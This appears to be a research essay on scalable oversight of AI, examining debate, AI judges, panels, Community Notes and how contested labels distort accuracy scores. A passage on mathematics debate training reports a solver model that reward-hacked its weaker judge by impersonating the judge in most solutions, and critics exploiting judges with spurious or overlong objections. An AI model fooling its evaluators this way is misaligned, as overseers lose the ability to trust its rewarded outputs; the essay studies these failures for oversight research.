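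The judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers told to be objective. When different models debated the same question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time. Carro and colleagues see this as evidence that its prior beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts, but it could also mean that one side usually had the better case. Without a reference label, it is hard to tell which explanation is right, just as it is hard to tell whether fact-checkers agree because they share a bias or because they are accurate.

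The models won more debates when they argued for the position they had originally preferred. This gives some support to the idea that arguing for something one doesn't believe is harder. But a model that sincerely held a false belief would have the same advantage, so the result doesn't show that debate favours the truth. GPT-5 rated the models' arguments against their own positions as clearer and more relevant, even though those arguments won less often.

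Speaking order also affected who won. When one debater could read the other's latest argument before replying, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of six model pairings. Researchers can detect this kind of unfairness even without reference labels, because speaking order has nothing to do with which answer is better.

### Are these judges like experts who disagree?

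Many judges in these experiments were wrong because they lacked information. Someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft probably doesn't know much about Concorde, rather than having studied its history and reached an unusual conclusion. A debater can correct that person by mentioning that Concorde carried passengers from 1976. The COVID-19 sceptics had firmer opinions, but someone can have a general view about vaccines without having read the research on a specific claim about masks.

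Disagreeing fact-checkers often have the relevant information already. Snopes and PolitiFact had both read the paragraph in which Ben Carson wrote "anyone", and both knew that congressional salaries had not risen. A debate could add little to what they knew about the facts. If Carro and colleagues are right that debate works mainly by supplying missing information, it would probably help less in such disputes than it did in their 2026 experiment.

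Debate could also help experts when they overlook evidence. PolitiFact lowered its rating of Joe Biden's crime claim after finding better figures, which an opposing debater might have produced sooner. Experts should also be better than the public at spotting weak arguments in their own field, so they might resist a dishonest debater more often.

But discussion doesn't always settle disagreements between experts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes an earlier project in which small groups of experts with opposing views on the risks of AI held months of structured discussion that "still yielded little convergence". The experts seemed to differ mainly in their forecasts and their ideas about cause and effect, much like people who disagree about whether Medicare for All would control costs. One project on a speculative subject can't show how experts usually respond to debate. But it suggests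 that a method that corrects a member of the public in an 11-minute session on COVID-19 may do much less for experts who still disagree after months of discussion.

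## Do oversight experiments test contested claims at all?

Most oversight experiments don't test contested claims. Researchers check a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, so they choose questions whose answers nobody seriously disputes. These experiments can expose an oversight method that fails even when the truth is clear, but they are much weaker evidence of how a method would perform on claims that divide fact-checkers.

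### Controversial claims with settled answers

The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues used claims chosen to provoke strong beliefs, which makes it look like an exception. But the researchers needed to know which claims were true, so they drew on Check-COVID, a dataset of expert-checked claims. GPT-4o screened the claims against six criteria, and the researchers finished the selection by hand.

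One criterion favoured claims that touch on people's beliefs, but others worked against contested claims. Each claim had to contain specific facts that reliable sources could confirm or refute. GPT-4o had to reject claims that depended on a particular date, referred vaguely to what "people say", or used terms too broad to verify. These rules are sensible, but evaluators often disagree precisely because a claim is vague or undated. The filter therefore removed many claims that experts would disagree about, even though it kept claims that divide the public.

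Some room for dispute remained. One published example is the claim that "stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread". Two epidemiologists could agree on what share of infections comes from people without symptoms and still disagree about whether it is "minor". But the dataset allows only one answer, true or false, and counts a judge who gives the other as wrong.

### What a faulty label does to a score

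Suppose every question has two possible answers. A judge is right with probability a, the reference label is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. The judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If 80% of the labels are correct (r = 0.8), a perfect judge scores 80%, a judge who is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and one who guesses scores 50%. Faulty labels shrink every difference in accuracy by a factor of 2r − 1, which is 0.6 here, so a method that made judges 10 points more accurate would appear to add 6. An experiment would need about 2.8 times as many verdicts (1 / 0.6²) to detect the smaller difference equally well.

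On contested claims the problem can be much worse. If two equally reliable fact-checkers give opposite verdicts and researchers record one of them at random, r is 0.5 and the factor is zero. A perfect judge then scores 50%, and so does a judge who is always wrong. Adding more such claims would not help. Researchers therefore have good reason to leave them out, at least while they use a single verdict as the label.

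Researchers can sometimes estimate r from how often two raters agree. If both are right with probability a and their errors are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this to 0.74 gives:

a = (1 + √(2 × 0.74 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.85

Two such raters are each right about 85% of the time, and a perfect judge would score 85% against either one. The equation has a second solution, 15%, which would mean both raters are usually wrong.

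This inference fails when raters share errors. Suppose two raters hold the same mistaken belief about 20% of the questions and err independently on the rest. They could agree 74% of the time while each answers only about 80% of the remaining questions correctly, or 64% of the total. We therefore can't tell from a 74% agreement rate whether the labels are 85% or 64% accurate.

Accuracy measured against the labels is even more misleading if the judge shares the labellers' mistakes. If the labels are 80% accurate, a judge who makes exactly the same errors as the labellers scores 100%, while a perfect judge scores 80%. If the labellers held a popular misconception, a debate that talked judges out of it would seem to make them less accurate.

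### Winning by interpretation

Even carefully chosen questions can be ambiguous. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, with AI models as judges. They dropped the business ethics questions from one popular set of exam questions, following an earlier team that thought the answers were not clear-cut enough. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was little or no better than having the judge answer alone.

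The researchers then read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The other twelve came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods from models. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the debater assigned the wrong answer won by interpreting it in a way that supported that answer.

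Twelve debates judged by a 2024 model are too few to show how common this is. The sample also included only failures, so the proportion found here, half, can't be applied to all questions. But the finding raises doubts about whether all six verdicts were mistakes. If a question has two reasonable interpretations and the label is based on one of them, a judge persuaded of the other may have correctly answered a different question. Snopes and PolitiFact disagreed in much the same way about what Ben Carson meant by "anyone".

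Deleting ambiguous questions makes accuracy easier to interpret, but it also removes the cases researchers could use to test whether an honest debater can expose an opponent's convenient reading of a question.

### Debate on mathematics and code

Newer experiments use questions with even clearer answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as its judge. In the simple version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short objection before the vote and received the share of unfavourable votes as its reward. In both versions, the researchers used the reference answers only to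 measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary impersonating the judge or another participant. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. A model trained directly on the reference answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the reference answers.

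This result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues describe, had a less encouraging result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

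Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without training the debaters. They chose 976 programming problems and 120 abstract visual puzzles after finding that most other benchmarks were too easy for current models or noisily labelled. A proposer gave an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, mostly by helping the judge reject wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no significant difference.

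Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers test for both conditions before relying on debate. On contested claims, the first test would need the labels that are missing. The second would also be hard to pass, because a judge can check an objection to a program by trying the input that supposedly breaks it, but no such check can settle how much credit a politician deserves for a partly accurate claim.

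Researchers have good reason to start with mathematics, because reference answers let them tell whether a rising reward reflects better solutions or a fooled judge. A method that fails in mathematics is also unlikely to work elsewhere. Success is harder to extrapolate, and Kenton and colleagues call its transfer to subjects without verifiable answers the most critical open question. They warn that a judge may find it much harder to distinguish persuasive arguments from sound ones in such subjects.

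This difficulty appeared on a small scale with their critic, which learned to produce objections about ambiguous wording in problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These objections sometimes won a few of the judge's votes but rarely a majority. They might work better on a claim like the one about congressional pay, where the fact-checkers disagreed only about how to treat the wording.

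### Judging safety research

AI developers face contested judgments in their own work too. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines plans to have AI agents do a growing share of AI safety research. It distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably say whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus exactly. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

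One such task is deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a more powerful successor. Another is estimating overall risk from many findings that share assumptions, so several may be wrong for the same reason. An agent trained on human approval would learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice and could keep making the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the error, but here the developer might deploy a dangerous system first.

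In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They hired ten researchers to score 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

When one researcher initially preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for revised preferences in which the researcher reported strong confidence, and these made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often each proposal could appear. They estimated that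 other researchers would match the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

So even a benchmark built for questions without a known answer ended up selecting the ones people agreed on most. Some of the discarded disagreement was probably noise. An analysis of the recorded discussions attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading a proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work. But careful reading would not remove the 23% that came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views on how to weigh qualities such as importance and novelty.

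The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs, slightly better than chance. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Doing well on those tests evidently did not make them good at judging research proposals.

A perfect judge could score higher than the human figure of 77%. If the labels and the other researchers' preferences were equally accurate and their errors independent, each would be right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would score about 87%. Fable 5's 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%. These figures assume that one proposal in each pair is better, which is doubtful if researchers differ over what makes a proposal good. The ten researchers also came from two organisations in the same field and may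 share some opinions, in which case the labels could be less accurate than the researchers' agreement suggests.

Faulty labels don't explain most of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers, because both were scored against the same labels. Some of the gap comes from Fable 5's tendency to reward the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions said not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question and the model could see it, Fable 5 matched only 31% of the labels, compared with 69% when the proposals answered different questions. There were only 18 same-question pairs, but hiding the question improved the accuracy of five leading models on them by an average of 17 points.

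### What a fair test could use

Researchers could test judges on claims that were once contested but have since been settled. The debaters and the judge would see only the evidence available before the answer was known. The later answer would serve as the label, so r could be close to 1 even if experts had been evenly split. Fact-checkers' archives contain some suitable cases. For example, PolitiFact changed its rating of Joe Biden's claim about crime after finding stronger evidence.

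*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a later reference of this kind for research proposals. Models read the scientific literature as of 2025 and propose new projects, and the benchmark measures how closely these match what researchers published in 2026. The reference doesn't depend on any reviewer's opinion of the proposals, but it records what researchers chose to do, and a whole field can choose poor projects. Factual claims that official statistics later confirm or refute would provide better labels.

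Such a test is fair only if the models did not learn the outcome in training, which rules out most old disputes for new models. It would also leave out claims that never get settled, which may include the Sanders claim, and the disputes that do get settled may have been easier from the start.

When experts disagree about a claim, researchers could record how the verdicts were spread instead of choosing one. Suppose seven of ten fact-checkers call a claim false. If the majority verdict is the label, a judge who is certain that the claim is false gets a perfect score. If researchers instead average the squared error against each fact-checker's verdict, that judge's error is 0.30, while a judge who puts the probability of falsehood at 70% has an error of 0.21. The second method rewards the judge for recognising how divided the experts are.

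Recording the spread also lets researchers report results separately for claims experts agreed on and claims they didn't. Baig and colleagues did this for their 92 pairs. Fable 5 matched the label on 64% of the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores supported it, and on 56% of the 16 where most went against it. Sixteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. *SoundnessBench* (2026), another test of how well models judge research proposals, compares labels derived from conference reviews with experts' own judgments. It then rescores the same model predictions using only the proposals where the two agree.

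An experiment on debate could do the same with existing material. Three fact-checkers labeled each of Allen and colleagues' 207 articles, and they were unanimous on only about half. If debate improved judges' verdicts on the unanimous half and left the others unchanged, that would be direct evidence that its benefits stop where experts disagree. A good score on the divided half would show only that judges had learned to predict fact-checkers' opinions. To test accuracy as well, researchers could record experts' verdicts on unsettled claims now, run the debates, and score the judges again if the answers become known.

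## Can panels of judges or graded verdicts replace a single judge?

A panel beats a single judge when its members are usually right and make different mistakes. AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of nine can be little better than two independent judges. Rating claims on a scale, splitting them into parts, writing down standards and letting judges abstain help more with disputes over wording and standards, but each either gives an AI system less to learn from or teaches it something other than the truth.

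### What a majority adds

Suppose nine judges vote on whether a claim is true, and each is independently right 60% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are:

P(at least 5 of 9 right) = Σ C(9, j) × 0.6ʲ × 0.4⁹⁻ʲ for j = 5 to 9 ≈ 0.73

If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 27%. Voting magnifies whatever tendency the judges already have.

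Judges who do well on average can still be wrong about some claims most of the time. Suppose they are right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the claims and 20% of the time on the rest. Replacing a single judge with a panel of nine raises overall accuracy from about 65% to about 74%, but lowers accuracy on the difficult quarter from 20% to 2%.

These calculations assume that the judges' errors are independent within each group of claims. If K judges each have an error rate of e, and c is the correlation between any two judges' errors, then the share of the panel that is wrong varies from claim to claim as follows:

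variance = e(1 − e)[1 + (K − 1)c] / K

For nine judges who are each wrong 20% of the time, the variance in the share of the panel that is wrong is 0.018 when the correlation between their errors, c, is 0. It is 0.089, five times as large, when c is 0.5. On average 20% of the panel is wrong in both cases, but correlated errors tend to fall on the same claims, where the judges who are wrong can outvote those who are right.

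The formula also shows that the panel has the same variance as K / [1 + (K − 1)c] independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise that number above two.

### Panels of AI judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine AI models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference label was the majority answer of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote matched the reference label 72.0% of the time, and its best member matched it 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns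 would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

Some of this correlation may come from the labels. If 55 people chose one answer and 45 chose another, nine models that chose the second would all count as wrong, although the question was arguably open. To allow for this, Kohli sorted the sentence pairs by how much people had disagreed about them. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, or 13.5% with finer sorting, so most of it seems to come from the models themselves.

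Other studies of AI panels had similar results. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the correlation reached 0.94 to 0.97 in juries made up of copies of one model, so nine copies would be worth barely more than one. Mixing models from different developers did not make their errors independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), juries that took the median score were not significantly better than their most accurate member on any of seven sets of graded answers.

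Small models gain little from voting either. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 of them could judge whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems were correct. The best was right 89.55% of the time. Juries of three drawn from the top five judges added only 0.06 points, and accuracy fell in every configuration in which the judges debated one another before deciding. But the judges could see the correct answer and only had to check whether the solution matched it, so the result shows that voting adds little to an easy comparison and is not direct evidence about contested claims.

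Hossain and colleagues recommend testing voting methods on trusted examples before choosing one to use on new data. This is good advice where trusted examples exist. For contested claims, a developer would have to test the methods on claims that experts agree about and hope that the chosen method also works on claims they dispute.

### When people vote after a debate

Carro and colleagues formed their human panels after the experiment by grouping people who had read the same debate. Across 72 groups of three, the majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence gave 45.8% before and 65.3% afterwards. Both improvements were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

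Most of this gain came from the debates. Of the 216 people in the groups, 19.9% corrected a mistake and 6.9% abandoned a right answer, so individual accuracy rose by 13 points before the researchers counted any votes. The groups' final accuracy of 65.3% is only four points higher than Carro and colleagues report for individual verdicts from a similar pool of judges. With 72 groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 75%, so the experiment does not show that a panel is better than one person who has read the debate. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups than simple voting did.

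The groups also followed their members' prior beliefs. After simple voting, groups in which most people started with the correct general belief were right 83% of the time, compared with 42% for the other groups.

Discussing the debate in small groups for up to ten minutes did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

The AI panels did not improve significantly after debates, whether they had three or seven members. Carro and colleagues had assigned each AI judge a correct or mistaken general belief so that half of the panels had a mistaken majority. An accuracy near 50% is therefore expected if the judges simply voted in line with those beliefs, and it doesn't show how a panel of ordinary AI judges would perform.

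Deliberation among copies of one model sometimes favoured the wrong side. In panels of three, outnumbered judges with the correct belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the mistaken belief switched to it 17.7% of the time. Requiring consensus reduced the panel's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The judges with mistaken beliefs may have been more persuasive, or may just have held to their instructions more firmly.

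Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did better, rising from 58.3% to 64.3% during deliberation. These judges also had different demographic personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing personas.

### Do AI fact-checkers agree?

*@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault and colleagues, examined about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests that users of the social network X made to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity in 2025. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated it true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, with Grok 54.5% of the time and with Perplexity 57.7%.

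The gap may be smaller than that. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a version of the same study with 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. An AI system that agrees with fact-checkers as often as they agree with each other could replace one of them on a panel without lowering the panel's overall agreement. However, it might not add any new information, since it might repeat mistakes that the other members already make.

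AI fact-checkers, like people, agree much more often on clear verdicts than on mixed ones. Wack and Warren submitted 600 of Grok's verdicts to a Perplexity model. Among the claims Perplexity could resolve, it agreed with Grok on 84% of those Grok had rated true and 80% of those rated false. It resolved 167 claims that Grok had rated mixed and called 100 of them accurate.

High agreement between models would not show that they were right either. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared the ratings of an open model, OLMo 2 32B, with those of experts and 11 other models. On comparisons of replies to the same hateful post, OLMo's average kappa was 0.39 with the other models and 0.11 with the experts. A developer who saw only the models' ratings would have overestimated how well they reflected expert opinion.

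### Giving credible judges more weight

A majority vote counts a careful fact-checker and a careless one equally. Altuncu and colleagues object to this and suggest giving each fact-checker a credibility score, which could then set the weight of its vote. They rank the fact-checkers on m factors and calculate:

credibility = (1 / m) × Σ (±cⱼ / rank on factor j)

The factors include years of experience, number of checks published, average article length and political bias as predicted by a language model. Bias counts against a fact-checker, while the other factors count in its favour. The coefficient cⱼ sets each factor's importance. Altuncu and colleagues set every coefficient to 1 because choosing better values would take further research.

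None of these factors measures whether a fact-checker's verdicts were right. A long article may be thorough or just wordy. Dividing by rank also exaggerates the leader's advantage, because with 39 organisations the score gap between first and second place is larger than the gap between second and last. Altuncu and colleagues present the scores as an example use of their dataset and leave the organisations unnamed, so it would be unfair to treat the scores as a finished method.

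Past accuracy would be a better basis for the weights. Altuncu and colleagues describe a system, AFCC, that uses past performance, though its creators have tested it only in theory and in simulations. Measuring past performance requires knowing which verdicts were right. Where nobody knows, judging fact-checkers by their agreement with the others would make the method circular.

Suppose fact-checkers A and B always rely on the same source and are right together 70% of the time, while C works independently and is right 80% of the time. A and B form the majority on every claim, so they always agree with it, while C agrees with it only 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). Weighting fact-checkers by their agreement with the majority would therefore give the least weight to C, the most accurate.

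Weighting judges by their accuracy on claims that records later settled would avoid the circularity. But a fact-checker who is good at checking salaries and budgets may be no better than others at judging predictions about health spending, where the weights would matter most.

### Community Notes and agreement across camps

Community Notes, which X uses to add context to misleading posts, is an alternative to majority voting that already operates on a large scale. Volunteers write notes, and other volunteers rate them helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X then publishes notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. This method selects for approval from both camps, whereas Allen and colleagues' study averaged the opinions of the two camps in politically balanced crowds.

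X's software predicts each rating with this formula, which Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall average, and iᵤ measures how generous rater u is. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the software infers from the ratings. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The remaining term, iₙ, measures the note's helpfulness beyond what generosity and viewpoint explain. To appear publicly, a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must meet several other conditions.

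Suppose that μ + iᵤ is 0.4 for every rater, and that the two camps have viewpoints of 0.8 and −0.8. One camp gives a note an average rating of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The formula fits these ratings with iₙ = 0.1 and fₙ = 0.5. If 80% of the raters come from the first camp, the note has a high simple average of 0.74, but its iₙ is still 0.1, so it stays hidden. A note that both camps rate at 0.85 gets an iₙ of 0.45 and can be shown.

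A note also needs enough ratings. The fitting method pulls iₙ towards zero, as if every note started with about nine ratings of no helpfulness. Under Laprevotte's formula, a note needs 72 ratings to reach 0.40 if those ratings point to an iₙ of 0.45, but only 18 if they point to 0.60.

### How accurate the notes are, and how rare

The published notes seem accurate, at least on some subjects. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and another in which notes and professional fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed.

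Coverage is the weak point of Community Notes. About 9% of notes on X get published, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta's similar system publishes 6%. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful had been broadly declining since May 2024. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in early 2026. Volunteers had written notes on 15.6% of them, and X was displaying a note on 3.3%.

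A post may lack a published note because raters disagreed about one, too few raters saw it, or nobody wrote one. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had met every condition in a reconstruction of X's main scoring system except the required helpfulness score (iₙ). About a third would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had, so a developer who treated every unpublished note as contested would mislabel many of them.

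X also does not display notes that confirm a post is accurate, although volunteers wrote 2,981 of them for posts in Wack and Warren's study. An AI system trained only on displayed notes would have many examples of misleading posts but none of posts confirmed as accurate.

Laprevotte proposes that X publish a Community Note once its ratings, compared on eight measures of support and opposition, are stronger than those of several notes X has already published. In a test on past data, X would have published 35,945 more notes under this rule. The rule makes decisions more consistent with earlier ones, but it would also repeat any mistakes in X's earlier standards.

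When opposing camps agree on a verdict, political bias is a less likely explanation for it, but both camps could still be making the same mistake. The method also depends on finding the right camps. X uses a single scale of viewpoints, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) tests whether adding a second scale would describe the disagreements better. Some disputes, such as the one over congressional pay, may have nothing to do with left and right.

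X has a version of the circularity problem too. Since September 2022 it has scored volunteers partly on whether their ratings match the final result, and those with low scores can't write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,202 people who rated notes before and after the change. The correlation between their ratings and what their viewpoints would predict fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Across all raters, the share on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and controversial topics began to attract fewer notes than other topics.

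Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that people in the minority began to rate strategically, anticipating the majority's view. This is plausible, but according to Wack and Warren, X revised its rating form on 3 October 2022, two days after the date that separates the before and after periods. The new form could account for some of the change. Less partisan ratings would also be a good thing if people were judging the notes more fairly.

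Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose behaviour is consistent, after adjusting for their viewpoint and generosity, rather than to raters who agree with others. Someone could then disagree with the majority and keep their influence. This predicted future ratings better than X's method. But a rater can be consistently wrong, and a method that predicts ratings well may not identify true claims.

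### Grading the verdict

Better voting can't settle a dispute over standards, so a developer might change what the judges record. The simplest option is to keep the ratings and penalise an AI system according to how far its answer is from the label. On a five-point scale with squared penalties, the penalty for answering Half True when the label is Mostly False is one-sixteenth of the penalty for confusing True with False. This suits the Sanders claim, where PolitiFact and the Post were one step apart, and it reduces the effect of borderline decisions and small differences in strictness.

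Graded verdicts give a system an incentive to choose the middle of the scale when it is unsure. If a claim is equally likely to be labelled True or False, choosing either end has an expected penalty of 0.5, while choosing the middle has a penalty of 0.25. The system would learn to answer Half True even to a yes-or-no question whose answer may be unknown, such as whether the rapper DMX had received a vaccine. Half True would then mean "unsure" as well as "partly accurate".

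Adding a label for unclear cases does not necessarily help. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that models scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the label "conflicting evidence", where 1 is perfect, and suggests that the label is poorly defined. On one dataset, random guessing scored 0.14 and two of the automated systems scored zero.

### Reporting the spread of opinion

A developer could also train the system to predict how experts divide, for instance that 60% would call a claim false. This works whatever the cause of the disagreement, because nobody has to resolve it, but the percentage alone doesn't show why the experts disagree.

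Measuring how much experts disagree takes many verdicts. If 60% of all experts would call a claim false, the share in a random sample of three will typically be off by about 28 percentage points, and the share in a sample of 100 by about 5. Allen and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per article, and at that rate 100 fact-checkers could spend a combined 50 hours on a single claim. Reward models that predict disagreement can generalise from fewer verdicts per claim, but so far they have not been very accurate.

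The larger problem is that the system is rewarded for predicting what experts will say, even when they are wrong. Its answer is still honest if the system presents it as a report of expert opinion and users read it that way.

### Splitting the claim and fixing the standard

Splitting a claim into parts addresses disagreements caused by judges focusing on different things. For the claim about congressional pay, a developer could reward the system for getting the facts about budgets and salaries right, without asking for an overall rating. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) describes a similar approach, in which online workers judged statements on seven separate dimensions of truthfulness. This made their judgments easier to interpret and more useful for predicting whether a statement was true.

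Scoring each part of an answer separately also multiplies the work, and the total score can mislead. An answer with nine trivial facts right and the crucial one wrong would score 90% if every part counted equally. The developer can prevent this by giving important parts more weight, but fact-checkers disagree about which parts are important.

Some disputes remain even when a claim contains only one fact. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news, gives the example of a claim that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could agree on what every government said and still disagree over whether that was "most states". A developer could decide, before anyone judges the claim, that "most" means at least 97 of the UN's 193 members and specify which kinds of statement count.

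Fixing the standard in advance deals with vague words and differences in strictness, and it takes little effort once the rules exist. For *NewsBench*, fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A rule about how literally to read "all" would have prevented that disagreement.

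However, the system learns to apply the rule, so readers who don't know the rule may misunderstand the answers. To score well, the system can look for statements that satisfy the rule's wording but leave a false impression. Rules also can't provide the evidence that predictions like the Sanders claim lack.

### Declining to answer

Abstaining makes sense when there isn't enough evidence for any verdict, as Snopes judged when it rated the DMX claim "Unproven". Abstaining can also keep a system from taking sides when experts disagree about a claim.

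Letting a judge withhold a verdict reduces the number of claims it decides, sometimes by a lot. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested five models, all now old, on 61,514 claims. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, but gave no verdict on 43.0% of the claims. GPT-3.5 was right 69.4% of the time and gave no verdict on 16.6%. If those accuracy figures cover only the claims each model answered, GPT-4o was right on about 42% of all claims and wrong on about 15%, while GPT-3.5 was right on about 58% and wrong on about 25%. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong verdict is compared with no verdict.

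A developer has to build that judgment into the reward. Suppose a system earns 1 point for matching the label, 0 for missing it and 0.7 for abstaining. It does best by answering only when it expects a more than 70% chance of matching the label. This discourages guessing, but the threshold applies to the label, which may come from a divided group of raters. If 60% of raters accept a well-supported finding and the label is one rater's verdict chosen at random, stating the finding earns 0.6 points on average, so the system would do better by abstaining, however strong the evidence is.
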